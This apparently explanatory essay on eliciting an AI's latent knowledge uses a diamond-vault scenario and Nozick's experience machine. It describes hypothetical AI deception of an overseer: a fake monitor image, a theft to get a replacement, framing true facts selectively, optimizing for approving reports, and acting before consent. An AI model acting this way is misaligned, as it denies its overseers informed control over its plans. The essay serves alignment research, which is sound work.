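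But someone still has to tell her about the plan, and a selection of true facts could sway her much as the film would. A briefing might spend an hour on how little diamonds differ from good substitutes and mention the theft once. We could check for this by predicting her answer after many briefings that present the same facts differently. If she accepts the swap after only three briefings in a hundred, those three probably swayed her by how they presented the facts. The check won't help if every briefing omits the same fact.

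### Reporting what happened

The reporter could also tell her what caused the picture and leave the judgment to her. After a swap, it might say that a thief took her diamond at noon and that the AI bought a laboratory-grown diamond to replace it. An owner who valued the diamond as an heirloom could then reject the plan, and one who wanted it for cutting glass could accept it, without the reporter having to know which kind of owner she was. A report on causes could also reveal if the AI had instead stolen the replacement from her neighbor. Reporting causes goes beyond ARC's criterion, which only forbids presenting the normal explanation as true when it isn't.

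She can't read a report on each of a million plans, so another model would have to predict her reactions. The AI would then search for plans with reports she would like. Even if every sentence in the reports were true, this search would favor reports that emphasized good news. Christiano and colleagues suggest having two AI systems debate which option is better, each supporting its claims by asking the predictor questions through the reporter. In their discussion of training data, they also suggest an AI critic that points out how a person's answer might be wrong. They admit that a sophisticated enough AI may be able to make people uncertain about anything.

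Reporting causes works less well when people can't understand them. Suppose the AI stops the thief with a technology people have no concepts for. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter say that something "beyond your ken" happened. The reporter could still tell us whether people are safe or are dead and only appear happy on camera, even if we couldn't understand how either came about. In the vault, it could say that the original diamond is still there, but it couldn't give the woman a cause she could judge.

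She loses much of the benefit of the AI if she rejects every plan like this, since it was supposed to find plans too complicated for her to follow, but if she accepts them all, she may approve some that she would have hated. She can still ask about outcomes she understands, like whether anybody got hurt and whether the diamond is the one she put in the vault, so the reporter needs a reading of "diamond" after all. The history reading is the safest default, at least when guarding has a good chance of working, because she can correct its false alarms.

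### Do people care about the cause itself?

Telling people about causes would have little point if they cared only about how things seem to them. The best-known argument that they care about more is in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank and believe it is really happening. He thinks we wouldn't plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

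In a 1989 version, Nozick describes someone whose happiness depends on deceptions they never detect. Critics pretend to admire this person's work, and the children who seem loving detest their parent. Nozick says few of us would want such a life for our own children. He says a person like this doesn't just want to take pleasure in these things but "wants them to be so". Similarly, the woman at the monitor wants the diamond to be in the vault, not just the pleasure of believing that it is.

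Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which produces in the real world any result you would have produced. He still finds this disturbing, because the machine would live our lives for us. If he is right, people can care about how a result came about even when it is real, which is a reason to report causes as well as outcomes.

Experimental results are less clear. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 students said they would rather live in reality than plug into the machine. However, Adam Kolber had pointed out in 1994 that people might also refuse to leave a machine they were already in. De Brigard's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) tested versions of this reversed choice, and in one, only 3 of 24 participants chose reality. Rowland's *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* (2017) asked people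 to compare two equally pleasant lives. The table draws partly on the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

| Question | Chose reality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Would you plug in? (Weijers) | 84% | About a third of those who refused ignored part of the story |
| Would you leave a machine you are already in, if life outside was less pleasant? (de Brigard) | 13% | Only 24 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32% |
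| Should a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine choose reality? (Weijers) | About 45% | All the participants were students |
| Should a stranger choose the real life or an equally pleasant one in the machine? (Rowland) | Over 90% | Participants couldn't say that the lives were equally good |

De Brigard attributes the first two results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He concludes that the usual reaction to the machine isn't evidence that people value being in touch with reality. He defends a similar view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). Weijers thinks the question about the stranger is relatively free of bias and that the answers give no strong evidence either way. Rowland disputes that biases make our intuitions about the machine worthless.

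Most of these studies ask people to weigh reality against pleasure. The owner of the diamond faces no such trade-off, because the monitor shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there. A closer comparison is Shelly Kagan's example of two businessmen whose lives feel the same, although everyone around one of them is deceiving him for personal gain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, intuitively, the undeceived man's life is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer similarly compare a real life with a life in the machine that feels exactly the same. They suspect that moral considerations distort the judgment that the real life is better, since only that life contributes to the world.

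That would be a good reason to discount the judgment in a debate about well-being, but not a good reason for an AI to ignore it, because people can want things for moral reasons too. Some of the students who refused to plug in said they had responsibilities to others. Similarly, an owner might be keeping the diamond for her sister, who would get nothing from a convincing picture of it.

Someone who cares only about experiences also loses nothing by having a truthful reporter. She can ask whether the monitor will show a diamond, and knowingly choose that image even if the real one is gone. If the reporter used the appearance reading, someone who cared about the stone itself would have no way to ask about it.

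Status quo bias does matter for deciding when to ask. If the woman learns about the screen after ten happy years, she may say the AI should leave it running, even though she would have rejected the plan at the start. If her later approval counted, the AI could put up the screen now and tell her the truth once she was used to it. She should therefore hear about the plan and decide on it before the AI carries it out.
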